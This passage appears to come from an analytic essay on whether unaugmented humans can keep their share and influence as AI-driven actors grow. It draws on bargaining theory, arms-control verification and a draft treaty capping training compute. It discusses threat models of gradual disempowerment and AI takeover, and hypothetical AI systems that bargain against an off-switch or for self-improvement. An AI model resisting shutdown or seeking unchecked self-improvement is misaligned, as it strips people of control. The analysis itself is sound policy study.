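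| 30 | 218 | 26,200 | 0.8% |

Suppose unaugmented humans start with 90 units of wealth that grow 3% a year, while the technological actors start with 10 units that grow 30% a year. The human share falls to half of the total after a little over 9 years, when (1.30/1.03)^t reaches 9, and to 1% after about 29 years, when it reaches 891. By then human wealth has grown from 90 to 213 units.

Humans have arguably lost nothing, since nobody took their property and they have more than twice as much as they started with. Britain's share of world output has been falling since the nineteenth century, but few British people would want to return to the living standards they had when it was highest. Bostrom accepts a version of this argument, in which competitors that reduce the share held by beings with lives worth living could still benefit those beings by increasing the total. He gives property-owning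 robots without feelings as a possible example.

The counterargument concerns things in fixed supply, such as land. Total wealth in the example grows about 213-fold in 29 years. If the price of land rises in proportion, people whose wealth has grown only 2.4-fold can buy about one ninetieth as much land as before. A farmer who owns her fields can stay or sell them and be rich, but a tenant can no longer afford the rent and has to leave. A tax on the market value of land could force out the owner too. So the 3% growth is a real gain for people buying goods that get cheaper, such as medicine or machinery, but the figure is misleading for anyone whose way of life depends on renting a field.

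Humans could also stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). The paper defines permanent disempowerment as having both little influence now and no realistic way of regaining it. In the figures above, humans still own nearly half of everything at year 10 and could probably tax or regulate the rest, but at year 30 they would depend on the technological actors' goodwill to do so.

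Bostrom considers a shrinking share a disaster even if its holders survive, because the winners would use up resources that could have supported far better lives. He is judging the whole future, and a farmer who cares mainly about her valley need not agree. By the narrower standard of coexistence, a falling share becomes a loss only when the price of necessities rises faster than human incomes, or when humans can no longer defend what they own, which can happen even if they are getting richer every year.

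### Could humans copy the winning strategy?

The table assumes that humans cannot invest in whatever is growing at 30%. If they could, and put a tenth of their wealth (9 units) into those enterprises at the start and spent none of the returns, they would hold about 48% of all wealth after 29 years instead of 1%. If they waited ten years before doing the same thing, they would hold about 9% by then.

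*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) proposes that for any strategy an AI system that does not share human goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money, so that its holders can decide later how to use it. The name comes from a proof about certain board games, in which the first player can always do at least as well as the second by borrowing the second player's strategy. Christiano treated the claim as an assumption for use in arguments and as something researchers might try to make true, not as an established fact.

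People who decline augmentation can copy some of this. A farmer can let an AI system manage her savings without augmenting herself. But if the winning strategy is to redesign one's own brain, she can copy it only by giving up what she wanted to protect. Even if the assumption holds, people would at best keep the share they begin with, so a community that owns a thousandth of the world's wealth could not expect to own more.

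In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and decision theory, pointed out that humans may also be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI adviser might carry out the strategy for them, but they would have to choose between an adviser that defers to their mistakes, and so falls behind, and one that acts on reasons they cannot check. Christiano replied that a person could give the adviser a broad instruction, roughly to acquire resources and keep the person in control of them. That would help with ordinary investment errors, but the farmer would still have to trust a report that she is in control.

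Copying would also change how people live. The 48% figure depends on humans leaving their returns untouched for 29 years, but farming families spend most of what they earn on land, children and repairs. If they opt out of competition, those who keep competing gain a larger share of influence, though Christiano was more concerned about people handing their resources to an AI system that did not share their goals. Assadi mentions a proposal that groups compete hard until they are safe, then turn to the life they value, but a person who wants to farm in this generation cannot put it off. The most practical arrangement may be a common fund that invests in the advanced economy while its members get on with their lives, as pension funds do now. Even a fund could miss the fastest growth if it happened in private companies whose shares outsiders could not buy.

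### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. Economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens. A state that gets its revenue from machines has less reason to please voters, and companies with few employees have more reason to lobby for rules that suit machines. Losing influence in one area therefore makes it harder for people to keep it in another. The decline may become irreversible even if each decision to use AI looked sensible at the time.

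Competition from AI could reach unaugmented people well before any AI system acts alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that humans will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams outperform people working unaided, but their work reflects human values less well, that work may still spread through the economy because it is cheaper or better made.

The loss might also be sudden. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix people and machines can reduce their human staff gradually as AI improves. But if an industry has already split into all-human and all-machine firms, a small improvement in AI can wipe out the human ones at once. Suppose a village workshop makes a chair for $100, while a machine-only firm's cost starts at $200 and falls by a fifth each year. The machine-made chair costs $102 after three years and $82 after four.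 The workshop keeps its customers for three years, then loses all those who care only about price. Communities that hope to be safe by keeping AI out of their own businesses could face the same sudden loss if they sell to everyone else.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written over a couple of days, argues most directly against Kulveit and colleagues. Humans may stop earning wages, but some will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems earn wages, easy copying may push their pay down to subsistence, and governments can tax anything above that. Humans with money would also shape culture through what they buy. The notes predict that power will become concentrated in a few hands, but argue that it is hard to see how the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies could all lose it if truthful AI advisers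 were warning them. They estimate that all humans losing power, even though AI does what its makers intend, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This reply addresses the risk to humanity as a whole well, but does little to address the risk to the farmers. If a few hundred people own nearly everything, humans have kept control, but the farmers depend on those owners and may be little safer than if the owners were machines. The notes also describe how everyone might still be disempowered. People with misgivings about AI use it less and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. Those who do join in tend to adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing.

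Giving every person a loyal AI representative would help only partly, because corporations and states get AI too. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* imagines a world in which individuals hold 60% of all capacity to act, and corporations and states hold 20% each. If AI triples individuals' capacity but multiplies that of corporations and states by ten, individuals' share falls to 31%, although every one of them has become more capable.

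Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the decline worse but neglect feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political organisation and people's dislike of pressure. A society heading for disempowerment would surely notice and fight over it, perhaps long before the technology arrived. Jedlička's historical parallels, which he offers mainly as illustrations, make it plausible that the decline would be less smooth than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but they cannot show that resistance would succeed. Strikes work while employers need workers, so people who mean to resist have a reason to start early. A country that resists successfully on its own may also lose ground to one that does not resist.

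### Three ways to prevent an evolutionary future

If local resistance only moves competition up to the level of states, a remedy has to work there as well. Assadi argues that an evolutionary future can probably be avoided only under at least one of three conditions:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but lead somewhere nobody wants.
- Strong multilateral coordination could do the same by agreement. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves.
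- A strong defensive advantage would let a community ignore its competitors. The sea once gave one to foragers on the Andaman Islands, until outsiders had ships that could reach them.

Bostrom is stricter and thinks only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could do it.

None of the three conditions guarantees a good result. A world government could itself decide to do without farmers. Assadi's claim is only that competition will decide the matter if all three are absent, which gives a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future:

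P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi recommends no particular numbers. For example, factors of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give a product of 0.336, or about 34%. If there is also a 10% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, the figure drops to about 30%. Someone who thinks the true probability is below 1% has to make at least one of the three factors very small, or all of them about 0.2. The formula is most useful for exposing this kind of overconfidence. Its result depends heavily on the numbers chosen, and even modest changes matter. Three factors of 0.5 give 12.5%, and three of 0.9 give 73%.

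The main objection is that the 34% product is a lower limit only if an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three conditions are missing. Even then, competition may be too weak or too slow to remake the world. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer, and Assadi concedes that such disadvantageous choices are common and can last. If there is a 50% chance that competition is too weak to matter, the 34% falls to 17%.

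Assadi replies that the present freedom may be temporary. Rich societies can afford inefficient choices, and technology changes so fast that no practice stays advantageous long enough to displace the rest. Both conditions could end if growth and invention slow down. However, selection can also be quick while technology is advancing, if one group grows much faster than another. If the other group in the earlier example grows 30% a year and humans grow 3%, the human share falls from 90% to 1% in 29 years. If the other group grows 4% a year instead, the same fall takes about 700 years.

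## Why rivals fail to agree on limits that would serve them both

Rivals rarely agree to limit even ordinary weapons, although coordination by agreement looks like the easiest of Assadi's three ways to prevent an evolutionary future. Agreement requires only that rivals see that a limit would leave them all better off, not a world government or an unbeatable defence. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output, and point out that states have mostly armed without agreed limits.

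### Why a deal should exist

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked the same question about war. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace when A's share x satisfies

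p − c_A < x < p + c_B

This range is as wide as the two costs combined. Making A stronger moves the range but doesn't close it, so a state's good chance of winning cannot by itself explain a war. Arms races are a similar puzzle, because both sides could keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons and save the money.

Fearon therefore finds some familiar explanations incomplete. The lack of a world police force leaves states free to fight, but it doesn't explain why they choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute. Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide, but the winner can compensate the loser, or the rivals can draw lots. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that a deal better than war exists even for these prizes, and the difficulty is getting both sides to abide by it.

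Fearon argues that sensible leaders could fail to agree on a way to avoid war, mainly because each side hides how strong or determined it is, or because one side cannot bind itself to keep the deal. He sets aside wars that leaders start irrationally or because other people will suffer the consequences, though he thinks both causes matter.

### Hidden strength

Suppose two rivals, A and B, dispute land worth 100 to each, and fighting over it would leave each worse off by 10. If A believes it has an 80% chance of winning and B puts A's chance at 50%, A wants at least 70 and B will concede at most 60, so no division satisfies both.

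Rivals who disagree about their relative strength could settle the question by talking honestly, but each can get better terms by overstating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, while Russian leaders refused concessions because they thought Japan was much weaker. Japan could not convince them just by saying that its troops were good, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia stop it.

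Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects humans and AI systems with conflicting goals to have more trouble judging their relative strength than human rivals do. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a conflict, and there has been no earlier conflict of this kind to learn from. People may also assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and so treat their own victory as certain. Governments have a milder form of this problem with each other, because they can count a rival's missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that they can't count its AI capabilities.

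Better measurement would help, but knowing more about a rival sometimes makes war more likely. Powell points out that in the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted. By late August 1939 it had a much clearer idea, and the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler. Hidden strength is also a poor explanation for long civil wars, because after a few years of fighting each side knows the other well.

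### A promise that will not hold

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides, but one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it, usually because power has shifted between them.

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.6 now but only 0.1 later. A war now settles who gets both prizes, and war in either period reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

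| | Declining side | Rising side |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 | 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Peace, conceding all of today's prize | 1 + 0 = 1.0 | 0 + 1 = 1.0 |
| Binding promise of 0.6 in each period | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The second row contains a zero because a later war would be worth only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the declining side. Once the shift has happened, the rising side can offer nothing and the declining side will accept. So even offering the whole of today's prize is not enough to prevent war, and the declining side attacks. Both sides would have done better with the binding promise, and the rising side loses 0.1 because it cannot make one.

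The example depends on the assumption in Fearon's model that the rising side dictates the later terms. A later war would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the rising side, so it could give up as much as 0.2 and still prefer peace. If the declining side could count on getting that 0.2, peace would be worth up to 1.2 to it, and it would not attack.

Powell measures each side's power by what it could secure by fighting. He shows that war is certain if the rising side's power grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, the value that fighting now would waste. In the example, the rising side's payoff from war grows by 0.1, from 0.7 to 0.8, while the surplus is 2 − 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.2, so war is avoidable if the later bargaining is less one-sided. But if the declining side's chance of winning today were 0.7, the shift would be 0.3 and the surplus would still be 0.2. The declining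 side would then get 1.3 from war and at most 1.2 from peace, whoever set the later terms.

The declining side in this model fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even though it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise never to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but it would clearly have had less reason to keep that promise as its army grew. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War on its own.

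A concession can also cause the shift. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands that he apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of its main reasons was that he might use them to press for more, and Finland and the Soviet Union went to war. A large advantage from striking first can also prevent agreement, because a side that keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike. In the land example, suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. A would then need at least 65 to keep the peace, but B would concede no more than 55.

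Powell adds a reason to fight that doesn't depend on a shift in power. If a state has to pay for deterrence indefinitely, one war that removes the threat may look cheaper.

### People facing a fast-growing actor

Goldstein treats humanity as the declining side. He expects AI systems to gain power as developers train them with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster still as AI takes over AI research. The jumps matter most because, in Powell's model, the shift in power between one round of bargaining and the next makes war certain. Some of the evidence for jumps is disputed, because other researchers have found that certain jumps in test scores come from all-or-nothing marking and that progress looks smoother with partial credit.

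Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power. An AI system would become weaker by agreeing to an off-switch and stronger by winning the right to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift power somewhat.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes to states instead. It argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before any state completes superintelligence. A state that expects to be at a rival's mercy in five years corresponds to the declining side in the table.

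Some unaugmented humans have much more leverage than others. Governments still control the power supply and the land that data centres need, so they have something like the 0.6 chance of winning. Their equivalent of war might be a forced shutdown, and they have a reason to act before they lose that leverage. The farmers in the valley have no such control. If their chance of winning a fight today is 1%, war is worth 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08 to them. They will not start one, so nobody has to offer them anything to prevent it, and the commitment problem leads to a peace whose terms keep getting worse for them.

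Goldstein also limits the model to AI systems with roughly human levels of power, and compares much stronger ones to people stepping on anthills, who lose almost nothing in the conflict. When one side has so little to lose, there is no surplus to bargain over. Unaugmented humans who want a lasting deal have to make it before AI systems become that powerful, and would need something to keep it in force afterwards.

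### What inspectors need to see, and what else they learn

Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for why states don't limit their arms, fear that a rival will cheat, is incomplete, because a state could prove that it was complying by letting inspectors go anywhere. But an inspector who can find a hidden weapon can also find the air defences. Inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating without making the inspected state easier to attack, and sometimes no level of access does both. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

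In their model, state B promises not to arm and state A rewards it. Let λ be the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds within one period, k its cost, and G what B gains if it succeeds. S is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an unfinished programme. If both sides value the future as much as the present, B keeps its promise when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

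The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating. B loses the reward if monitors catch it. It also loses the reward if it succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone can see a finished weapon. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. With λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, G = 6.5 and S = 2, the two sides are equal when τ is 0.5, so monitors need at least a 50% chance of catching the programme in each period.

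Security sets an upper limit on τ. Suppose inspections that push τ above 0.4 would reveal so much to A that it would rather attack than keep the deal. Compliance needs a τ of at least 0.5, so no inspections can work. If the upper limit were 0.7, any τ between 0.5 and 0.7 would work. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, there would be no upper limit, and a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat.

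States can limit arms without inspectors when their spies and satellites are good enough. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or aircraft. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Wider limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted for fear of revealing its weaknesses.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to overthrow it. The inspections never reassured Washington, and its continuing suspicion contributed to the 2003 invasion. The United States also had grounds for suspicion, since Iraq had hidden much of its earlier weapons work and planned to resume it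 once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study, in which the trade-off appeared, account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. This figure doesn't measure how much of the spending a better form of inspection would have prevented.

The trade-off is worst for things that are small, quick to make and easy to mistake for civilian products. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how the overlap between military and civilian uses affects the chances of cooperation. Most technologies that might leave unaugmented humans behind have this overlap. A laboratory that edits embryos to prevent disease has much the same equipment as one that edits them for intelligence.

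### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it three years later. In between, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories and factories that grew to employ tens of thousands of people and worked to turn diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. Western governments understood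 the scale of Biopreparat only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had kept an offensive programme.

The formula's τ was very low because the fermenters that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and satellite images cannot show which they are growing. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that states in this position would not make a deal, yet they did, probably because the United States gave up little by signing the treaty. It had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones. The case is therefore evidence against the theory's account of when states sign treaties, but it supports the theory's account of when they comply.

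Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's biological sites, but within a few years the visits had broken down in disputes over access. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors. It argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would still expose its defensive research and its companies' trade secrets. If that was right, detecting cheating required more access than states could safely give.

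The Soviets may also have had doubts. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. The American renunciation was real, but without inspections the Soviet Union had only the American government's word for it.

### New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, took effect in 2011. It limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged detailed data, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year.

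Satellites could count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads on each missile, so inspectors chose a missile and looked under its nose. The trade-off was mild because the hosts could cover each warhead, which let inspectors count them without seeing the design. This worked for nine years. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty, saying that Western support for Ukraine made it impossible to allow inspections, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Ukrainian drones had struck one of its bomber bases two months earlier, and Vladimir Putin accused the West of helping. He may have had other motives, such as putting pressure on Washington. But a country does have more reason to keep foreign inspectors off an airbase that is under attack, so the war made inspections riskier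 for Russia even though the treaty and the missiles had not changed.

Putin and the Biden administration both promised to respect the caps anyway. For three years each side relied on what it could see from outside, and estimates of Russia's warhead count became less certain. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit for parts of 2024.

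In September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's caps for one more year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump called the offer a "good idea", but his government never formally answered it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). That left the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century (PBS News, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, 2026). Six days after the treaty expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

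Trump wanted a better treaty than New START, which his officials complained left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. They also wanted to deal with China's fast-growing arsenal. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators in 2010, argued for an interim one-year extension in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026). She warned a Senate committee that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could add them faster.

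No replacement treaty has followed. In late September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). China was still resisting a three-way treaty in November (Outlook India, 2026, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026) in the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that shared aim doesn't limit any weapons. Washington and Moscow both seem ready to deploy more, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

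New START showed that rivals can solve the inspection problem for large, countable weapons. Its end had more to do with China's absence than with inspection, because a cap agreed by two leading powers is worth less to each of them as a third grows. China says the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first. That is a reasonable position, but China also has an incentive to wait, since it can bargain for more once it has more weapons. Any agreement among today's most advanced AI companies or states would face the same difficulty with a fast-growing newcomer.

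Bad relations alone don't explain why rivals fail to agree on limits. States have achieved arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, during the Vietnam War.

### Proofs that reveal only one fact

If inspectors would learn too much, one remedy is to limit what they can see. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi suggests that such methods might one day let a state prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without revealing how.

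In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that an object is a real warhead before its owner gets credit for dismantling it. In a simplified version, suppose a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through to a detector, and this number is secret. The owner loads two detectors with 700 counts each before the inspector arrives. The inspector decides at random which detector goes behind a warhead taken from a deployed missile and which goes behind the object under test. If both detectors finish on 1,000, the objects match, and the inspector never learns the secret number.

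An owner who wanted to pass off a fake that let 400 neutrons through would have to load one detector with 600. The inspector would then have an even chance of putting that detector behind the real warhead and seeing 900. Over five rounds, the owner would avoid detection only one time in 32. Researchers have since tried the method on simple metal objects.

But both sides have to trust the equipment. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, whose entrants had to write warhead-checking software that looked legitimate to expert readers but was designed to give false results. The winning program approved objects containing very little nuclear material. Stricter programming methods might have exposed that trick, but two governments could still misread the code they had written together.

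A proof of this kind also works only on what the owner presents. It could have made New START's inspections less revealing, but it would not have exposed Biopreparat, because the Soviet Union would not have declared it. Inspectors still need access to hidden sites. Methods for checking AI development, such as tracking chips, have a similar gap wherever the work can continue without what inspectors track.

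### Smaller steps, slower growth and deposits

Proofs don't help with a promise that someone will later want to break. Powell's result suggests making power shift in smaller steps instead. Suppose there are now three periods with a prize of 1 in each, and the declining side's chance of winning starts at 0.5. War still costs each side 0.1, and the rising side sets the terms. War at the start is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.4 to the declining side.

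If the declining side's chance of winning drops straight to 0.1, a war in the second period would be worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it. Peace is then worth at most 1.1, less than the 1.4 it could get from war in the first period, so it fights. If its chance drops to 0.3 first and reaches 0.1 in the third period, a war in the second period would be worth 0.5. The rising side can then keep the peace by conceding 0.9, then 0.5, then nothing, for a total of 1.4.

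This is a gain, since nobody fights and the rising side gets 1.6 instead of 1.4. But the declining side still ends with nothing, and it would make little difference to the farmers whether they lost their land in one year or over thirty. Gradual change can therefore prevent a war without securing coexistence.

Fearon notes that a rising side may also gain by giving up some of its new strength if this prevents an attack. In the original two-period example, suppose it holds back so that the declining side's later chance of winning is 0.3 instead of 0.1. The declining side can then expect 0.2 in the second period, and a concession of 0.9 today brings its total to the 1.1 it could get from war. The rising side keeps 0.9 in all, compared with 0.7 if they fight. So restraint can benefit even the actor that is pulling ahead, provided its rival can still threaten it and can check that the limit is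 real. Goldstein's proposal to cap increases in AI capabilities follows the same reasoning. He also suggests giving AI systems territory or a place in democratic institutions, while other proposals would give them rights to own property and make contracts.

Another remedy is a deposit. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should hand over a large sum in advance and lose it if they break the terms. In the two-period example, the deposit could be small. If the rising side concedes the whole prize today, it needs to promise only a little over 0.1 later, and a deposit slightly larger than that amount would make the promise believable.

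Fast growth weakens deposits, though. If an actor's wealth grew as fast as the abilities of the farmers' neighbours, a deposit of half its present wealth would be only about a two-thousandth of its wealth after thirty years, and it might be willing to forfeit it. The deposit would have to grow at the same rate. Somebody would also have to hold it where the depositor could not take it back, which gets harder as the depositor becomes the strongest party. Some services already use cryptography to hold money without a bank, but Assadi reports that their main users so far are criminals, for purposes such as ransomware.

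### AI systems that could bind themselves

AI might solve the commitment problem more directly. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to show one another their code, so each can check what the other will do, or to alter themselves so they cannot break a promise. Others imagine "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce a deal without further orders from either side. If the rising side in the table could hand its second-period decision to such a machine, it could credibly offer 0.6 in both periods.

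Assadi doubts that rivals could trust a treaty bot. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code will consist largely of numbers that neither humans nor the systems themselves can read as a plan. As with the warhead software, rivals would worry that one of the bot's builders had hidden something in it. Future technology may favour deception over openness. Developers also replace their models often, so a promise built into one model will not last unless something binds the next model to it.

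Rendall and colleagues mention that binding commitments could create openings for coercion as well as cooperation. A mechanism that made a state's promises reliable would also make its threats reliable. For example, a state that had irrevocably ordered its machines to attack unless a neighbour gave way would be very hard to bargain with.

Whether a treaty bot protects unaugmented humans depends largely on who makes the promise it enforces, and to whom. The two powers that took the unaugmented communities' 40 units of energy would find such a bot very useful for enforcing how they split it. The same machine could guarantee the communities their 40 units, but only if somebody with bargaining power insisted on it when the two powers wrote its instructions. Today that could be elected governments, for as long as the companies and AI systems still need something those governments control.

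## Proposed limits on superintelligence and the talks between the United States and China

Elected governments could still write the rules for superintelligence, because AI companies depend on them for land, power and access to chips. The most detailed draft of such rules comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades.

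The United States and China have agreed to far less than the proposed limits, and nothing they have agreed to requires anyone to slow AI development. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI and promised a channel for warning each other about incidents. In November, according to the United States, they also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions.

### What the draft would ban and allow

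Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No laboratory can safely test whether an AI has this ability, so Scher and colleagues propose limiting the computation, chips and research that might lead to it. Any unauthorised development beyond the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

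Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The draft has four rules about this number:

- Runs of up to 10^22 operations would need no permission.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list.
- Runs above 10^24 would be illegal.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement would be illegal above 10^23.

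The upper limit is low compared with the computation already used to train models that anyone can download. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they expect negotiators to revise it.

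Under the proposed limits, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track because few factories can make them. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to data centres to check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of the in-person inspections.

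The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections, and each country would also use its own intelligence services to check the other. The council could admit more countries, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. The farmers in the valley would have no seat, so their interests would depend on the two governments, as they did when the two powers divided the energy.

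The halt would end when researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in aligning AI with human intentions, and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Leaders might also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. These optional conditions matter most to unaugmented people, because a halt would stop the most advanced actors from becoming much more capable, but companies could still replace workers with existing AI.

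Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful technology and the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors, and create surveillance powers that a government could abuse. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This comparison is fair only for readers who think superintelligence is coming soon, because anyone who doubts that would be accepting the surveillance to guard against a danger they consider remote.

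### What counting chips can prove

Chips, like the missiles under New START, suit inspection because they are expensive, specialised and countable. Training a leading model also takes thousands of chips. The cap on unmonitored clusters makes a large illegal run very slow, but does little to stop a medium-sized one. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, so a permitted cluster of 16 running at half speed would take four years to reach 10^24 operations. It would pass 10^22, where the owner needs permission to continue, in about two weeks.

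Better algorithms would weaken the cap every year. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given ability level has fallen threefold each year. The next table applies that rate to a model that needs 10^24 operations when the agreement starts.

| Years of progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 chips at half speed | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
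| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years | At the upper limit |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months | Needs approval |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months | Needs approval |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 54 days | Needs approval |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days | Needs approval |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 6 days | Needs no permission |

After five years, a model that had been at the legal limit would need no permission. The council could lower the thresholds by a factor of three each year to keep up, but it would eventually be regulating home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress at once.

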